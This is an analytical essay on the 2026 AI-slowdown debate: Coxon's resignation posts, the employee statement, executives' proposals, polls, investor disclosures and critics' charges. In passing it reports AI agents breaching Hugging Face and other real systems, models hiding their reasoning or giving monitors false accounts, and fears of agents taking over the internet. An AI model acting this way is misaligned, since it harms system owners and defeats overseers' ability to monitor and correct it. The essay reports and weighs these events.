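On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon speed up AI research until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

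The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, and its wording was mild. It began by saying that AI could make the future much better but that this was "not guaranteed". Nate Soares objected that engineers who feared a bridge might collapse would not describe the bridge that way. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, defended the wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but they would probably not have endorsed one that accused them of gambling with people's lives.

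Mowshowitz also cites a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The other employees didn't necessarily disagree, since some may not have seen the statement and others may have feared the consequences. An early copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names even though their employers supported what they were asking for.

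### Coxon's posts and Hubinger's reply

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining at the two companies. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives voice fears in private that they play down in the press. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

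Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed within a day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

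In these replies, several people building AI said under their own names that they think it might kill everyone, which confirmed the part of Coxon's warning about what AI developers believe. Outsiders can't test whether AI will do this, and the developers' agreement is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because they work in the same field, talk to each other and see much of the same research. Their numbers also differ sevenfold, and their short posts don't explain where either number came from.

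### Plain claims, an insider's standing and lost equity

In his central sentence, Coxon named a harm and a date in words anyone can follow. But he wrote only that the harm "could" happen, without giving a probability, and his posts contain little about how it would happen. He was also vague about the remedy. He wrote that preventing a global race might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable, in a passage that appears in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*.

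An ordinary reader can't impose such a ban. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that the posts left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Witte expects fear appeals to fail under those conditions.

Plain wording doesn't explain why so many people saw the posts. Leike's message was nearly identical but had only 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that "the world is in peril". His post had about 1 million views in the first 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg, and more than 7 million in total, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. These figures overstate the number of readers because X can count the same person more than once.

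Coxon's job gave him access to the people whose beliefs he was describing, but he was not reporting a particular cover-up. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He feared that pressure to race would lead the company to skip steps later. His posts therefore gave executives no specific fault to correct, whereas the OpenAI employees who had emailed about unmonitored tests had identified one.

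He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, so it is hard to believe he was trying to raise the company's value. But he had worked there for only four months, and he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong about the danger.

### From group chats to chief executives

Many of Coxon's colleagues had been discussing the same fears. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. Staff at several companies then urged top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. That Thursday, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who stayed in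 their jobs to consider how to use their leverage.

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had reasons to resist a slowdown, since both companies were planning to sell shares to the public and feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law. Altman still told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the breach of Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving agents might do if they were more capable. He proposed three steps:

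- independent evaluators with the kind of access employees have
- common safety standards, and limits on the pace of development, among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to Financial Express's *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), and Elon Musk called Amodei "right".

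Amodei proposed less than many of the worried staff wanted. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He also argued that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). He had reportedly said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had left because he would not take part in the race, and Amodei planned to stay in it.

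### The posts or the breach

The breach had started to change minds before Coxon posted anything. By 29 July, Altman was discussing the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 3 September, lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the reports of rogue agents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Coxon said the breach had made agreements between American companies more feasible and had added to the worries that made him resign. Some of the effect of his posts was therefore also due to the breach.

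The posts probably affected the timing of the executives' statements more than the content of their proposals. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and Amodei gave two reasons, neither of which was Coxon's resignation. But thousands of employees were suddenly watching how their leaders would respond, which would have made it harder for an executive who had been considering a public commitment to wait.

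Other events at the time make it hard to isolate the posts' effect. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Many Americans were also angry about data centres, the computer complexes that run AI. Lichtenberg suggests that this anger had prepared the public for a warning, and that Coxon's posts may also have set off an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not the evidence has improved. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

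### What companies and governments did next

The promise to bring in outside evaluators is the easiest result to check. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Evaluators inside a company can find evidence that Coxon could not publish, but neither company has given them power to stop a release.

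Anthropic and OpenAI both kept building more capable models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month that more than two dozen people told Mills about debates inside the two companies over unreleased models. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful of these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

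That testimony is more specific than Coxon's, but the sources were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the models. Even if all two dozen people worked at the two companies, they would be less than 0.2% of the combined staff. The debate included a proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as the breach of Hugging Face had already shown.

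Politicians reacted quickly but took little action. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Six of them later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures resemble part of what staff had asked for, but they came after both the breach and the posts and do not limit the pace of development.

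### What the polls show

American opinion changed less than the view counts might suggest. Reuters/Ipsos polls offer the best comparison for the posts, because they asked the same question in August, after the breach, and again in the four days to 20 September. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, the true change could be anywhere from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise.

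| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI having a negative effect on society? | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | Little different (March 2026) | 53% |
| Liberals concerned that AI could end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned that AI could end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The question about daily life comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of its two surveys was taken before the breach and the posts, and the other after both. If either event had transformed people's general view of AI, the answers should have changed. People may still have changed their minds about catastrophe in particular, which the question about daily life doesn't measure.

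The figures for liberals and conservatives come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. They were collected three years apart, and most of that time passed before the breach. Among all Americans, concern about AI ending humanity fell from 46% in YouGov's 2023 survey to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was already rising again in 2025, before the events of 2026. The earlier fall suggests that this kind of fear can fade.

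Polls taken after the posts differ widely on how many people fear extinction. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll, 37% thought AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or would almost certainly do so, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, 65% a high risk to jobs and 73% a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction probably comes from the wording, since someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think unlikely.

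In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. But the poll can't show how many had thought so in the spring.

Politicians also can't tell from people's fear how they will vote. Before the breach, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Repeating those two questions would test political impact better than asking again whether people are worried. If the share naming AI as a top issue had risen to 20%, a senator would have a reason to act even if the share who thought extinction likely had stayed the same.

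### Investors as an audience

Investors heard the same warnings while Anthropic was preparing to sell them shares. ynet's *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* reported that the sale might raise up to $100 billion and value the company at about $2 trillion. Anthropic has since gone public.

American companies that offer shares to the public must describe the main risks to the investment in a section called "risk factors". Investors can sue over false or misleading statements there, so a company has more to lose from an error in this section than in an essay. The risk of being sued also gives lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of. An investor may find a catastrophe listed between lawsuits and the loss of key staff, with no indication of which the company worries about most.

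In an invented example, an AI company might write:

> Our models could act in ways we do not intend and cause catastrophic harm, which could damage our reputation and financial results.

This gives a vague scenario and no probability. It also describes the damage as a loss to the company. If a model shut down a country's hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares, and the sentence covers them only through the lawsuits they might bring. Hubinger's post would tell an investor far more, because in it a senior researcher put the risk of extinction above 10%, though that is one person's estimate and nobody checked it for the prospectus.

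Risk factors can also make a real event sound hypothetical. American courts have held that a company may mislead investors if it warns that something "could" happen when it already has. An AI developer whose models have broken into outside systems should therefore say so and give the number of known cases, which would help investors more than stronger adjectives would.

### Panic, hoax or marketing

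Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, agreed that caution was warranted but said the warnings were "becoming a panic". CBS News reported that Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Critics also argue that restrictions could let China overtake the United States.

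Neither Huang's profit from chip sales nor Coxon's sacrifice shows who is right. Some evidence supports Sacks. In the Politico poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a much stronger claim than Hubinger or even Williams had made. But most people's answers don't suggest panic. Very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the country needed it to compete, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

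"Hoax" is the weakest of the three criticisms, because it implies that the people giving the warnings don't believe them. Coxon gave up shares, and hundreds of employees signed a warning that might lead to limits on their own work. The breach of Hugging Face was also real. These facts make deliberate deception unlikely, though they don't prove that AI could cause extinction.

The charge of marketing is harder to dismiss in Amodei's case. A company can make its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the view that the essay was a ploy ahead of the share sale. A leading company could also gain from rules that make it more expensive for rivals to catch up. Anthropic had launched a new model on 1 September, and Amodei named no launch that he would delay. However, he invited outsiders to publish criticism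 of his company just before he asked investors for money, which is some evidence against the charge. Executives, investors and the public can reasonably give his words less weight than the evaluators' reports.

### GPT-2 and the cost of false alarms

Sceptics can point to an earlier warning from some of the same people. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the researchers who worked on GPT-2. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

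OpenAI said it was unsure whether the full GPT-2 model would cause serious harm, and it used the nine months before the full release to look for misuse. The warning would have been a false alarm if OpenAI had predicted serious harm, but a delay to check for misuse can be reasonable even when nothing bad happens. Still, many people remember only that a company called a model too dangerous to release and then released it, and they may take the next warning less seriously.

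Amodei now says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months of his essay, a group of misbehaving agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to check this prediction by September 2027 and report how close the models have come. Coxon's claim that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade can't be checked this way, because if everyone is still alive in 2030, he can still say that it could have happened.
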